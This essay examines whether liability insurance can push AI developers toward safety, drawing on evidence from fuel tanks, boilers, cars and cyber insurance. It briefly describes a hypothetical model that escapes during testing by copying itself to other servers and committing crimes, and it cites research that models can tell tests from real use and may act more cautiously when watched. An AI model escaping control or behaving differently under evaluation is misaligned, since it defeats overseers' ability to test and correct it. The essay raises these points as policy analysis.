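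Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that strict liability for manufacturers brings in the insurer that is better at preventing accidents. A health insurer pays when a power tool injures a customer, but it doesn't know which tools its customers own. The manufacturer's liability insurer can examine the design, quality controls and sales figures. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's insurer should be able to learn more about a model than the insurers of the thousands of businesses that use it, which is a reason for the developer to buy the insurance.

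The abstract of *Outsourcing Regulation* comes close to claiming that government need not set any safety standards. In some areas, according to Ben-Shahar and Logue, the law is reduced to simple rules about who is liable, and people turn to insurers for "both risk coverage and safety instructions". But the body of the article concedes that insurers' interests don't always match society's, and most of its examples come from activities that government also regulates. Property insurers, for instance, rate how well towns enforce their building codes, which puts pressure on local officials to enforce them better, but government still has to enact the codes and employ the inspectors.

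### Abraham and Schwarcz's reply

Abraham and Schwarcz replied in 2022 that this case relies on the wrong comparison. They argued that insurance makes customers less careful, and that most of what insurers do about safety only partly offsets this. In the $1 billion example, replacing the flat premium with one that depends on the developer's conduct raises its spending on care from nothing to $4 million and halves its chance of an accident. The insurer could truthfully advertise that improvement, but a developer able to pay the full damages would have spent the same $4 million without insurance.

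They also doubt that insurers have enough reason to reduce risk any further, because their rivals would share the benefit. In the earlier example, a $10 million research project would save each of five AI companies $4 million, but none of them would fund it alone. If each company has a different insurer, no insurer will fund it either, because it would spend $10 million to save $4 million. An insurer that covered all five would save $20 million and should fund the project. Adding insurers therefore won't get shared research funded unless a few of them cover most of the industry or they agree to pay for it together.

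An insurer that works with a single customer faces a similar problem. Suppose it spends $1 million helping a developer fix its security. When the policy comes up for renewal, a competitor can offer the developer a lower premium that reflects the improvement, without paying for any of it. The first insurer therefore has at most a year or so to earn back its money. It could ask for a longer contract, but then it would have to guess the risk of technology that doesn't exist yet.

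Competition may also lead insurers to charge too little to win customers. Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, argue that each insurer gains in the short term from safer customers, but that the industry depends on risk and has a long-term interest in preserving it. This seems the weakest of the objections, because an insurer that did less to reduce risk would lose money on claims straight away and would share any later rise in demand for insurance with all its competitors. Abraham and Schwarcz, though skeptical themselves, don't fully accept it either.

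A more serious problem, which Trout also acknowledges, is that liability insurers pay when customers lose lawsuits, and customers can lose fewer lawsuits without causing less harm. Research on insurance against employment claims found that insurers mostly coached employers on how to avoid being sued, and did less to improve the workplace. Suppose that for $1 million a year, the developer's lawyers could keep damaging test results from victims and so halve the chance of losing in court. With no other precautions, this would reduce expected payments from $20 million to $10 million. The $4 million precaution achieves the same reduction, but hiding the results would cost a quarter as much and prevent no accidents. Trout expects strict liability to make this less tempting, because a victim who doesn't have to prove carelessness needs the test results less.

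### When insurance should reduce harm

Trout distinguishes how far customers fall short of the right level of care before they buy insurance from how much of that gap insurers are able and motivated to close. The earlier debate often conflated the two. If liability already works perfectly, insurers have nothing to improve, and any moral hazard is a pure loss. So Trout begins with why a firm might be too careless even though it is liable.

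Firms may spend too little on safety even when they are liable for accidents. The familiar reason is that a firm may be judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay all the damages it would owe. Trout adds several others. Competitors may benefit from a firm's safety research. A firm may expect the government to rescue it or its victims after a disaster. One firm's accident can ruin the whole industry's reputation, but that firm bears only part of the damage. Managers may be overconfident, especially about disasters they have never seen. A company that is short of money may cut safety spending because it is more likely to fail from lack of profit than from a lawsuit.

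Insurance doesn't correct all of these problems equally well. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric doubt that it helps companies in financial trouble, and would prefer to require them to hold a minimum amount of assets. Trout replies that such a requirement could push more firms toward bankruptcy, and that insurers can refuse cover or enforce a safety code as well as adjust the price. But he concedes that in this case insurers can be expected only to ensure a minimum level of safety, not the most efficient level of care. That falls short of the original claim for liability and insurance, which was that money goes where it does the most good.

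Trout expects less improvement when the victims are the firm's own customers. A company that sells dangerous drills loses sales, which already gives it some of the incentive to be careful that liability would. Neighbors poisoned by a factory can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere. The most room for improvement is in large, infrequent accidents that hurt outsiders. Trout's AI example is a model that, while still in testing, copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

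How much insurers do to change their customers' behavior depends on the customers, the risk, the insurers and their market. Large companies are easier to influence than households, because one inspection can prevent a large loss and the company keeps better records. High policy limits give an insurer more reason to investigate before an accident, because it can't afford to learn from a few claims first. Trout thinks specialized insurers do better than general ones, and that mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders, do best. Insurers have more reason to do research when the market has few of them, though competition can sometimes increase their efforts too.

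Trout's approach is better than setting success stories against failures, but it doesn't yield a forecast, because Trout doesn't measure the effects and several of the factors work in opposite directions. Catastrophes leave the most room for improvement but provide the fewest claims from which an insurer could learn what works. Whether high policy limits make up for the missing claims is an empirical question, and Trout relies most on the example of nuclear power. The better studies of insurance and accidents mostly deal with smaller, much more common risks.

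### Leaking fuel tanks

The best test of premiums that vary with risk comes from gas stations. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay at least $1 million for a leak. They could buy private insurance or, in some states, join a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that charged stations the same price however likely their tanks were to leak. By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its gasoline tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund, and station owners there had to turn to private insurers, who charged less for safer tanks.

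Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, used 14 years of data on individual facilities to compare tank leaks in Michigan with those in surrounding states that kept their funds. After the change, the share of Michigan's tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to the other states. They estimate that this prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, saving around $400 million at an average cleanup cost of $125,000 per leak. Leaks fell because owners closed or replaced the tanks most likely to leak before they leaked.

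The design deals with three objections. Normally it is hard to tell whether insurance makes people careless or careless people buy more insurance. Here the owners had little choice, because a subsidized state fund was a better deal for both safe and risky stations, and they bought private insurance only when the fund closed. The expectation of fewer leaks does not seem to have led Michigan to close its fund, since the evidence at the time pointed to a larger future cleanup problem there than elsewhere. Owners with private insurance might have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, but federal law set a penalty of $11,000 a day for failing to report a leak.

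Michigan's change was like moving from the flat premium in the $1 billion example to the one that depends on conduct, and its station owners responded as the theory predicts. This strongly supports P2. The support for insurance in general is weaker because Yin and colleagues compared two kinds of cover, so we can't tell from their result whether stations with private insurance leaked less than they would have with no cover. Abraham and Schwarcz could reasonably say that private insurers removed a moral hazard that the state funds had created.

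The result also supports only the weak claim, in which government sets how much cover firms must carry. Federal rules required new tanks to have leak detection and corrosion protection, and older tanks to have leak detection by December 1993 and corrosion protection by December 1998. The government also specified how owners must clean up leaks. These rules applied in every state, so they don't explain why Michigan did better than its neighbors, but they mean insurers were improving on a government standard. Ben-Shahar and Logue rightly use the study as a prominent example of insurance reducing moral hazard, but it isn't an example of government leaving safety to insurers.

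Compulsory insurance can still make the government's job easier. An official can check whether a gas station has a policy much faster than whether its corrosion protection works. The insurers could also estimate the risk of a leak, because they could find out how old a tank was, what it was made of and whether it had a double wall, and they could learn from thousands of leaks how much each of these mattered.

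### Oil wells in Texas

Oil and gas producers in Texas provide evidence about firms that can't pay for the harm they do. A small company can drill a well, sell the oil and go bankrupt before anyone makes it pay for contaminated groundwater or an abandoned well. A 2001 Texas law made it harder for producers to avoid these costs. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used administrative records to compare how small and large producers responded to the law.

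Small firms' environmental records improved substantially and their production fell. Larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production. Some expensive drilling stopped, and Boomhower suggests that its cost to society may have exceeded its benefit. An earlier version of his paper reported that about 6% of producers left the market immediately, and that output fell by about 4% on average among the smallest 80% of the firms that stayed. As the theory predicts for judgment-proof firms, some became more careful and others left the market once they had to bear more of their costs.

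The American Economic Association's summary of the study describes the law as a requirement to buy private insurance, but Texas collects a bond. A surety company promises to pay the state if the driller fails to meet its obligations, and can then try to recover the money from the driller. A liability policy transfers the loss to the insurer, whereas a bond leaves it with the driller for as long as the driller can pay, so a bond creates little moral hazard. The surety does charge risky firms more, based on their finances and safety history, and this part of the result also applies to insurance. But the Texas evidence shows only that making firms financially responsible can reduce harm, not that an insurer can take on a firm's losses and still make it more careful.

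Ordinary pollution policies do cover the customer's losses, and the evidence on them is less encouraging. Chen and colleagues (2022) found moral hazard in environmental liability insurance.

Government rules were in force throughout the Texas study too. The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, decides when and how drillers must plug their wells and what they must do to protect groundwater. The bond guarantees money to meet obligations that the state has already defined, but only up to a fixed amount that depends on how many wells a company has. Even a well-designed requirement does no good above the amount it covers. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift* reports that 31 companies worth more than $50 billion filed for bankruptcy in Texas in 2020 and left behind many abandoned wells. A campaigner it interviewed expected taxpayers to pay for plugging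 them.

### Boilers and workplaces

Steam boilers come closer to supporting the strong claim than tanks or wells do. In 1866 a group of businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, founded a company to insure factory boilers, which often exploded and killed people. It sold inspection and insurance together. An inspector looked for corrosion, cracks and faulty valves, told the owner what to repair, and could recommend against renewing the policy. The insurer spent much of its premium income on these inspections. They made commercial sense because an inspection cost little compared with an explosion, and a trained person could see most of the faults that caused one.

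At that time, federal law regulated boilers on steamboats, but few states had much law about boilers in factories, so for several decades insurers decided what a safe factory boiler looked like. But nobody had to buy the insurance, and hundreds of boilers still exploded each year. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Two years later the state adopted detailed rules for boilers, and mechanical engineers drew up a national code soon afterward. Today most states require regular inspections and allow insurers' inspectors to carry them out. There is no good comparison group for the early period, so nobody can say how many explosions the insurers prevented. The history does show that an insurer can set and enforce a technical standard on its own, but that government eventually had to extend the standard to owners who hadn't bought a policy.

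Workers' compensation relied less on employers' own choice to insure. Employers under the system had to pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault, and usually had to insure against the cost. Most states adopted it from the 1910s on, though many early laws let employers opt out, and they commonly excluded farm workers, domestic workers and small firms. Trout says that insurers then put inspectors and engineers to work, and that better technology and practices cut injury rates by 50% between 1926 and 1945. That figure has no comparison group either, so the insurers' contribution cannot be separated from the effects of newer machines, stronger unions and the decline of some dangerous trades. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite more direct evidence that experience rating improved safety, especially at larger firms. In coal mining, however, the economic historian Price Fishback found that fatal accidents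 rose in states that adopted workers' compensation. He thought that preventing them would have meant closely supervising miners who worked far apart underground, and that employers found it cheaper to pay for the accidents.

Federal workplace safety regulation didn't cover most employers until the 1970s, so insurers had more influence over safety in this period than they usually do. But states already inspected factories and mines and decided what employers owed for each injury. This period fits the weak claim, in a form that gives insurers a great deal of responsibility.

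### Cars

Car insurers have done the most to solve the problem of shared research. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit funded by car insurers, buys new cars, crashes them and publishes the results. The ratings help buyers choose safer cars, so manufacturers redesign cars that perform badly. The Institute can't order a recall, and it doesn't need to know how any particular person drives. Trout explains that insurers paid for this research because a few groups of them, with about 80% of the market, could reach an agreement that hundreds of millions of drivers could not. He adds that insurers were more credible judges of safety than manufacturers rating their own products.

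Ben-Shahar and Logue think the Institute's ratings are good enough for government to hand over most of this work to insurers. The federal government began publishing crash test results in 1979 and the Institute began its own crash ratings in 1995, although Ben-Shahar and Logue present insurers as having started well before the government. Insurers added harder tests than the government's, such as crashes in which only part of the front of the car hits the barrier. Every car in these tests already had to meet federal safety standards before it could be sold, so this too supports only the weak claim. Trout also notes that insurers rarely cooperate in this way.

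Deaths per mile driven fell by 90% over the 20th century, and Trout credits insurers with part of that. Insurers probably deserve some credit, but better roads, seatbelt laws, campaigns against drunk driving and improved emergency medicine also contributed.

Compulsory car insurance may even have increased road deaths. The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) studied US states between 1970 and 1998, when many of them made liability insurance compulsory, and found that as more drivers bought insurance, more people died on the roads. Trout cites this result, though it is hard to square with his framework. People who drive without insurance are often judgment-proof because they have little money, so by his reasoning insurance should have made them more careful. One possible explanation is that a cheap policy doesn't justify much individual attention from the insurer. The insurer sets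 the premium from things like age, address and past accidents. Until recently it had no way to know whether a driver was speeding on a given day, so the premium didn't vary with driving behavior it couldn't observe.

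## Whether insurers can tell a safer AI company from a riskier one

Car insurers could not see how their customers drove, and an AI insurer would have a harder version of that problem. Premise P3 is that insurers can tell safer developers from riskier ones. To do that, an insurer has to know which practices make an AI system less likely to cause losses, and then find out whether a particular company follows them.

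The nearest precedent is cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and other computer failures. Cyber insurers also had to judge complicated software that kept changing, and Schwarcz and Wolff base their case against P3 on how badly those insurers did it.

### What people expected of cyber insurers

In 2002, California passed the first US law requiring companies to tell people when a breach had exposed their personal data. Victims sued, and insurers started selling coverage for the lawsuits. By 2012, the Department of Homeland Security wanted this market to grow because it expected insurers to improve security. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, officials and companies thought insurers would do this better than government. They expected insurers to learn from claims which defenses worked, offer discounts for them, and revise their terms at each annual renewal, while a regulation could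 take years to write. Supporters of AI insurance now make nearly the same argument.

The market did grow. But according to Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers never worked out a set of best practices and spread them through discounts.

### Why premiums did not follow security

Cyber insurers had too few reported incidents to learn from. Breach laws covered only personal data, so a company that had lost trade secrets or paid a ransom usually did not disclose it. Old claims were also a poor guide to new ones because attackers changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020, claims for ransomware, which locks a company's files until the company pays, rose so fast that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

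Companies don't have to report most AI incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that if a criminal uses a chatbot to write malware, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. A government agency could learn of more incidents because it can order every company to report, while an insurer hears only from its own customers. This supports a reporting law but doesn't by itself justify government safety standards, since insurers could use the reports too. In Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), Wolff says she expects that disclosure rules could widen the range of AI risks insurers can price.

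Insurers also had trouble finding out how secure their customers were. They mostly relied on long questionnaires that asked, for example, whether a company used multi-factor login (a password plus, say, a code sent to a phone). A company could honestly answer yes and still have old accounts without it. Joerg Proeve, a consultant who used to help run a cyber insurance business, recalls in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that half the time, applicants who ticked that box hadn't set it up properly. This is one man's recollection, but it fits Schwarcz and Wolff's account.

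Closer inspections could drive customers to a competitor, and the money at stake was often too small to justify them. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) models how often insurers should check the answers of customers who claim discounts. It puts the median loss from a data breach at an information company at $170,000 and the yearly chance of a breach at about 1.5%. Multiplying these gives about $2,550 a year, which wouldn't pay for much of an engineer's time. The average loss is higher because a few breaches are enormous, but the low figure for a typical breach helps explain why an insurer would settle for a form.

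This part of the objection is weaker for frontier developers. In the earlier example of a $1 billion accident, expected claims were $10 million to $20 million a year, so the insurer could easily afford a $500,000 audit. There are also only a handful of these companies. The comparison with cyber insurance works better for the thousands of ordinary businesses that use AI models, because most of these businesses would be too small to inspect closely.

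A government inspector wouldn't lose customers by asking hard questions and could have a legal right to the answers. The agency would still need people who could understand those answers, and it would be competing with insurers to hire them from the same companies.

Schwarcz and Wolff say that most cyber insurers based premiums on a company's revenue and industry because they couldn't measure its security, and they expect AI insurers to do the same. Some cyber insurers offered discounts for security, but a discount that depends on a questionnaire rewards companies for their answers, which may not reflect their actual practices.

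Even a thorough inspection wouldn't have shown insurers how much each defense helped. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM survey in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked access controls for their AI systems. The 97% figure is evidence that access controls help only if they were more common among companies that avoided a breach. An insurer has to compare customers who made claims with customers who didn't, and it needs to know which defenses both groups really had.

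In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan, which earns money from selling cyber policies, attempted this comparison using its clients' questionnaires and claims. Companies that had hardened their systems, for instance by removing insecure default settings, were nearly six times less likely to suffer a successful attack. Companies that used multi-factor login, the safeguard insurers are best known for requiring, were only about 1.4 times less likely to suffer one, and only if they used it everywhere that mattered. The study relied on companies' own answers, so it may understate the value of doing either properly.

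A government agency wouldn't automatically know which safeguards work either, as Schwarcz and Wolff concede. Insurers may even have an advantage, because the results of ten insurers with different requirements can be compared, while a single national rule leaves nothing to compare it with. But the insurers would have to pool their records to make the comparison.

### Investigations that insurers never see

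The best evidence about which defenses fail comes from investigations after breaches, and lawyers usually control those investigations. In the United States, a company generally doesn't have to tell its opponents in a lawsuit what it discussed in confidence with its lawyers. That protection can extend to experts the lawyers hire, so companies let their lawyers hire the forensic investigators who work out how the intruder got in. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others about the effects of this practice.

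Insurers almost never received anything in writing from the investigators and usually got a phone call instead. Lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements to the client, and increasingly told them not to write a final report. One insurance broker described lawyers who presented their findings on slides and wouldn't let insurers keep a copy or photograph the screen.

Insurers accepted this partly because a cyber policy also pays for lawsuits. A report that showed the customer had been careless could add millions to a settlement the insurer would have to pay. Its lessons would prevent other breaches, but many of those would be at companies insured by competitors. Some insurers also admitted that they wouldn't know how to read a forensic report. After the ransomware losses of 2020, one underwriter rebuilt the company's pricing model from personal judgment because there was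 so little real data.

Insurers can write policies that require customers to share investigators' reports. Schwarcz and colleagues heard of one insurer that had drafted a policy requiring every such report, and of another that refused to pay a claim until it saw one. An AI insurer could include this requirement from the start, if its competitors did the same.

Regulators and police had trouble getting these documents too, so an agency with ordinary powers might learn no more than an insurer. But a legislature can change the rules. Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping the investigation confidential while requiring companies to disclose specific evidence about what went wrong. That would help insurers and others learn which safeguards work.

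### What a good loss ratio can hide

Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced the risk fairly well overall. His evidence is the loss ratio, which is claims paid as a share of premiums earned. In 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya malware spread worldwide, and NotPetya alone caused about $3 billion in insured losses. Yet the US cyber insurance industry's loss ratio that year was 32.4%, lower than in the years before. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 but has returned to earlier levels after insurers raised their premiums. Trout blames the surge on the pandemic, which few insurers had planned for. Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the ransomware spike to 2019, too early for the pandemic to explain it.

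The 2017 figure is less impressive than it looks. Trout says that insurers usually aim for a loss ratio of 40% to 60%, and that a ratio below 40% suggests they are charging too much. Much of NotPetya's cost also fell outside cyber policies. The drug company Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion on its property insurance. Such claims don't count toward cyber insurers' loss ratio, however well or badly those insurers priced their policies.

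A good loss ratio also can't show whether an insurer can tell careful customers from careless ones. Suppose an insurer has five careful customers, who will each cost it an average of $50,000 a year, and five careless ones, who will each cost it an average of $150,000.

| Pricing | Careful firms pay | Careless firms pay | Total premiums | Expected claims | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same price for all | $200,000 | $200,000 | $2 million | $1 million | 50% |
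| Price follows risk | $100,000 | $300,000 | $2 million | $1 million | 50% |

An insurer can do equally well whether or not its prices reflect each firm's risk, but only prices that do give a careless firm a reason to improve. Trout accepts that the loss ratios are weak evidence of how accurately insurers price individual customers. Abraham and Schwarcz's skepticism about insurers as regulators is therefore compatible with a profitable market, which Abraham now predicts. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Sharkey (2026) expect worries about insuring AI liability to prove exaggerated, partly because cyber insurance also started small and now thrives.

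Competition should put pressure on the insurer that charges everyone the same. A rival that could identify the five careful firms could win them all by offering cover for $120,000. The first insurer would be left with the careless firms, and its loss ratio would rise to 75%. If uniform prices last for years in a competitive market, insurers probably can't tell careful firms from careless ones cheaply enough to make it worthwhile.

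Trout argues that even if insurers can only set crude premiums, these still restrain a company's activity level, because a bigger company pays more. For frontier AI, this depends on how the insurer measures activity. Trout's example of a catastrophe is a model that escapes during testing, when it earns no revenue, so a premium based on revenue would not discourage the test. A premium based on computing power, or on the number of AI agents the company runs internally, might do better, and an insurer could check either figure without judging how safe the model was.

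### Scans and required safeguards

Cyber insurers changed their methods after the ransomware losses. According to Trout, they now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, often with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the information. They also agree on some safeguards to require of customers, including multi-factor login and software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack. Wolff's account in Tufts Now is milder than her work with Schwarcz. She writes that insurers made better recommendations as they gathered more data, and that regulation became more active after a cyberattack on a major US oil pipeline.

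Scans from outside seem to help predict claims. Reinsurance News describes a study by the broker Gallagher Re of more than 47,000 companies and over 1,000 claims. Companies in the fifth that scans rated riskiest were more than twice as likely to make a claim as those in the safest group, and more than three times as likely to make a ransomware claim. Gallagher Re estimates that insurers could cut their loss ratios by up to 16.4% by using scans alongside basic company data to focus on the worst fifth of risks, according to Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re study links cybersecurity gaps to higher insurance claims*. Gallagher Re advises insurers, and companies that sell scans supplied the data for its studies, so both benefit if insurers believe these results.

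The scans partly measure a company's size. One of the stronger predictors was the number of internet addresses a company manages. Gallagher Re's *Beyond Revenue* found that the size and complexity of a company's "digital footprint" improved predictions based on revenue, industry and country. Its *Scanning the Horizon* (2024) found the same for data on which outside providers a company depends on, such as Amazon's cloud business. Charging more for a large network makes an insurer's prices more accurate but doesn't reward companies for taking more care.

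A measure of how careful a company is can predict claims well but become less reliable once an insurer offers discounts based on it. Suppose companies that install security updates within a week make half as many claims as others, mainly because they have good security staff who do many other things well. If the insurer offers a discount for quick updates, careless companies can automate their updates, collect the discount and still make nearly as many claims as before.

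There is still no independent study, like the one of Michigan's gas stations, of whether claims fell because insurers required a safeguard. Insurers probably have the data for one. Policies renew throughout the year, so customers that renew in January must meet a new requirement months before those that renew in July. Comparing the two groups' claims during those months would give a fair test. Until someone does this, the case for required safeguards rests mostly on the judgment of people who sell insurance. Even the Geneva Association (2026), which represents insurers, acknowledges that "market realities may blunt" their influence on security.

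Outside scans won't carry over well to AI. Proeve notes that an insurer could test how easily a hostile message misleads a company's public chatbot, but it couldn't see how much money the company's AI agents can spend, what data they can reach or who approves their decisions. The insurer would need access to internal systems, which customers resist because they fear it will use what it finds to deny a claim. Insurers also have a reason not to look, because one that discovers a weakness and does nothing about it may be sued, as Proeve learned when he worked in cyber insurance. A regulator wouldn't face that risk of being sued, but companies would still have reason to hide information from it because it could fine them.

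### Driverless cars and frontier models

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to build reasonably reliable models of some AI risks, such as driverless-car crashes, which are frequent and hard to hide.

There is already good evidence that insurers can tell a safer AI company from a riskier one. In December 2024, the driverless taxi company Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re published a comparison of Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with a benchmark for human drivers, based on more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. Waymo had nine property damage claims, 88% fewer than the 78 or so expected from human drivers over the same distance. It had two injury claims, both still open at the time, which was 92% fewer than the expected 26 or so. Waymo had an obvious interest in the result, but Swiss Re's business depends on getting such numbers right, and liability claims are what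 an insurer would need to predict.

The study compares one company with human drivers, whereas P3 requires insurers to compare AI companies with each other. They could do so with data from enough miles. If a second driverless taxi company had twice Waymo's rate of property damage claims, then over 100 million miles each, Waymo would have about 36 claims and its rival about 71. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. A fleet of 2,000 taxis that each drove 50,000 miles a year would cover that distance in a year. If a software update made the cars worse, insurers would soon see it in the claims from a fleet that size.

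The cost of claims is harder to predict than their number. In 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software and awarded the victims more than $240 million. One award like that would cost more than repairing thousands of dented bumpers. Car insurers have always had this problem, though. Government can also judge these risks fairly well. Since 2021, US regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, which lets regulators compare companies directly, although insurers know more about what each crash cost.

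Frontier developers produce nothing like this record. In the earlier example, a careful developer had a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion accident and a careless one had a 2% chance. An insurer would need 1,000 years of experience with each kind to see ten accidents among careful developers and twenty among careless ones. Even if it insured five of each, that would take 200 years. Developers replace their models within months, so most of that experience would come from models no longer in use.

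Frontier developers do face other claims, but these could easily mislead an insurer. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, one of the largest payments so far, to settle a copyright lawsuit over books it had used. That settlement doesn't show whether its models are likely to help someone attack a power grid. Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, such as the one Adam Raine's parents brought against OpenAI, are more relevant to safety, but a company that handles distressed users well could still be careless about cybersecurity.

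### Whether tests can replace claims

Insurers could test the models instead of waiting for losses. Trout thinks people exaggerate the problem of missing data, because every new risk lacks it at first. He adds that stress-testing an AI system is fairly cheap, unlike stress-testing a nuclear power plant. Testers can red-team a model, which means deliberately attacking it to see how it fails.

An insurer can learn a lot about common mistakes from cheap tests. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay invoices. If the agent makes no serious error in 30,000 realistic trials, the insurer can be about 95% confident that its true rate of such errors is below one in 10,000. If a rival's agent makes twice as many errors per payment, it will lose roughly twice as much money, so the insurer can use the test results to set different prices for the two companies.

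The connection is much looser when people misuse a model on purpose. Suppose a red team gets past one model's safeguards on 1% of attempts and another's on 2%. If each attempt is independent, the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

where q is the chance of success on each attempt. A scammer who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of getting past the first model's safeguards and a 99.8% chance with the second. One model looks twice as safe in the test, but the insurer should charge almost the same for both. If the developer bans users after a few suspicious attempts, the difference matters again. The insurer therefore needs to know how the developer monitors its users as well as how the model performs.

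Most existing tests aren't designed to measure losses. Many are benchmarks, which measure how well a model performs a fixed set of tasks. A model that writes better code may make fewer mistakes for its users and also be more helpful to hackers, so a higher score could mean more claims or fewer. The broker Gallagher Re considers current evaluation methods unfit for underwriting, Rosanes (2026) reports in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. According to Global Reinsurance, the broker wants evaluators to test systems under realistic and hostile conditions, repeat the tests as models change, and measure how consistently models make decisions and how they fail.

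Proeve writes that before an insurer could set prices from test results, the results would have to correlate with how often losses happen, correspond to how large they are, and work across a whole portfolio of customers. He has seen no public demonstration of this. Insurers could demonstrate it within a few years for errors like mistaken payments, by recording each customer's scores when it buys a policy and comparing them with later claims. This method would not work for catastrophes, because there would be no claims to compare.

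Test results can also mislead insurers when a model behaves differently in real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use far better than chance, though not as well as people could. If a model acts more cautiously when it detects a test, 30,000 clean results are much weaker evidence that it is safe in real use.

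It also matters who runs the tests. Developers test their own models and hire outsiders to test them. Weil would rather rely on insurers, who lose money when they are wrong, but the company that tests a model isn't always the one that pays the claims. Proeve complains that evaluations aren't independent when the same company also sells insurance for the AI systems it evaluates. Government testers, such as those at the UK's AI Security Institute, don't profit from selling models or insurance. They can also use secret information about weapons that insurers are unlikely to see, which probably makes them better judges of the most dangerous capabilities.

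An imprecise result is also more useful to a regulator than to an insurer, because the regulator only has to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, while the insurer has to put a price on the danger. In the $1 billion example, a $4 million precaution cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. If the insurer underestimates both probabilities by a factor of ten, it will offer a discount of only $1 million, and the developer won't take the precaution. If it overestimates them by a factor of ten, the discount will be so large that the developer also pays for the extra $5 million of precautions that aren't worth their cost.

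An insurer this uncertain would do better to refuse to cover any developer that hasn't taken the $4 million precaution. Like a regulator, it would then have to decide that the precaution was worth requiring without knowing how much it reduced the risk.

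## What insurers cover, exclude and require of AI companies today

Insurers can refuse to cover a risk they can't price, and by late 2026 dozens of American insurers had sought the right to refuse AI risks. P4 is the premise that developers buy enough cover and insurers offer it. Whether it holds depends on the customer. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic build models, while deployers use models in their own business, like an airline that answers passengers with a chatbot. Most AI insurance on sale is for deployers and for companies that sell them AI products, although the argument for liability and insurance is mainly about developers.

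### Cover that nobody priced

Most deployers that have insurance against AI losses have it by accident. A general liability policy pays when a business injures someone or damages their property, and older policies don't mention AI, so they can cover harm it causes. Insurers call this silent cover. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers carry is silent, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report.

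For deployers, silent cover satisfies P4 but not P2, the premise that premiums vary with conduct. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". A deployer therefore pays the same premium whether or not anyone checks the AI's work.

Developers' contracts leave much of the risk with deployers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that Anthropic and others offer comparable terms. The main exception is intellectual property, where developers promise to cover claims against their customers. Suppose a clinic pays $100,000 a year for a model, and the model's mistake costs it $3 million. The clinic can recover at most $100,000 from the developer. Its insurer can claim no more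 than the clinic could, so it usually has to absorb the rest, even though the developer is best able to fix the model. An injured patient can still sue the developer because the patient never agreed to those terms.

### The right to exclude AI

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks from corporate policies (The Decoder, *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*). Berkley's proposed wording removed cover for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation of AI use would be enough to exclude a claim. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Berkley wrote this exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and trustees, and it also applies when a policyholder fails to notice that someone else's content was AI-generated.

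Verisk, which writes the standard policy wording that most US insurers use, made it much easier to do the same in general liability policies. Since January 2026 insurers have been able to attach any of three Verisk forms. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. The second removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to products and finished work. According to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, the definition of generative AI covers systems that are trained on data and can create "content or responses". This clearly includes chatbots but may not include software that steers a car. Verisk is considering more exclusions, including one for AI agents.

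Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a builder who uses AI only for one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the broadest of these exclusions could remove cover for the claim.

State regulators have approved more than 80% of requests for AI exclusions, according to a report in The Information cited by CSIS. CSIS also says more than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Rosanes traces the most quoted figure, 2,369 exclusions in 49 states, to Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace that searched state filing records up to July 31, 2026. Trades Coverage found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia, of which 2,369 were already in force. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes the 2,369 as exclusions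 filed for general liability policies, but the search covered several kinds of policy, and the figure counts only exclusions in force.

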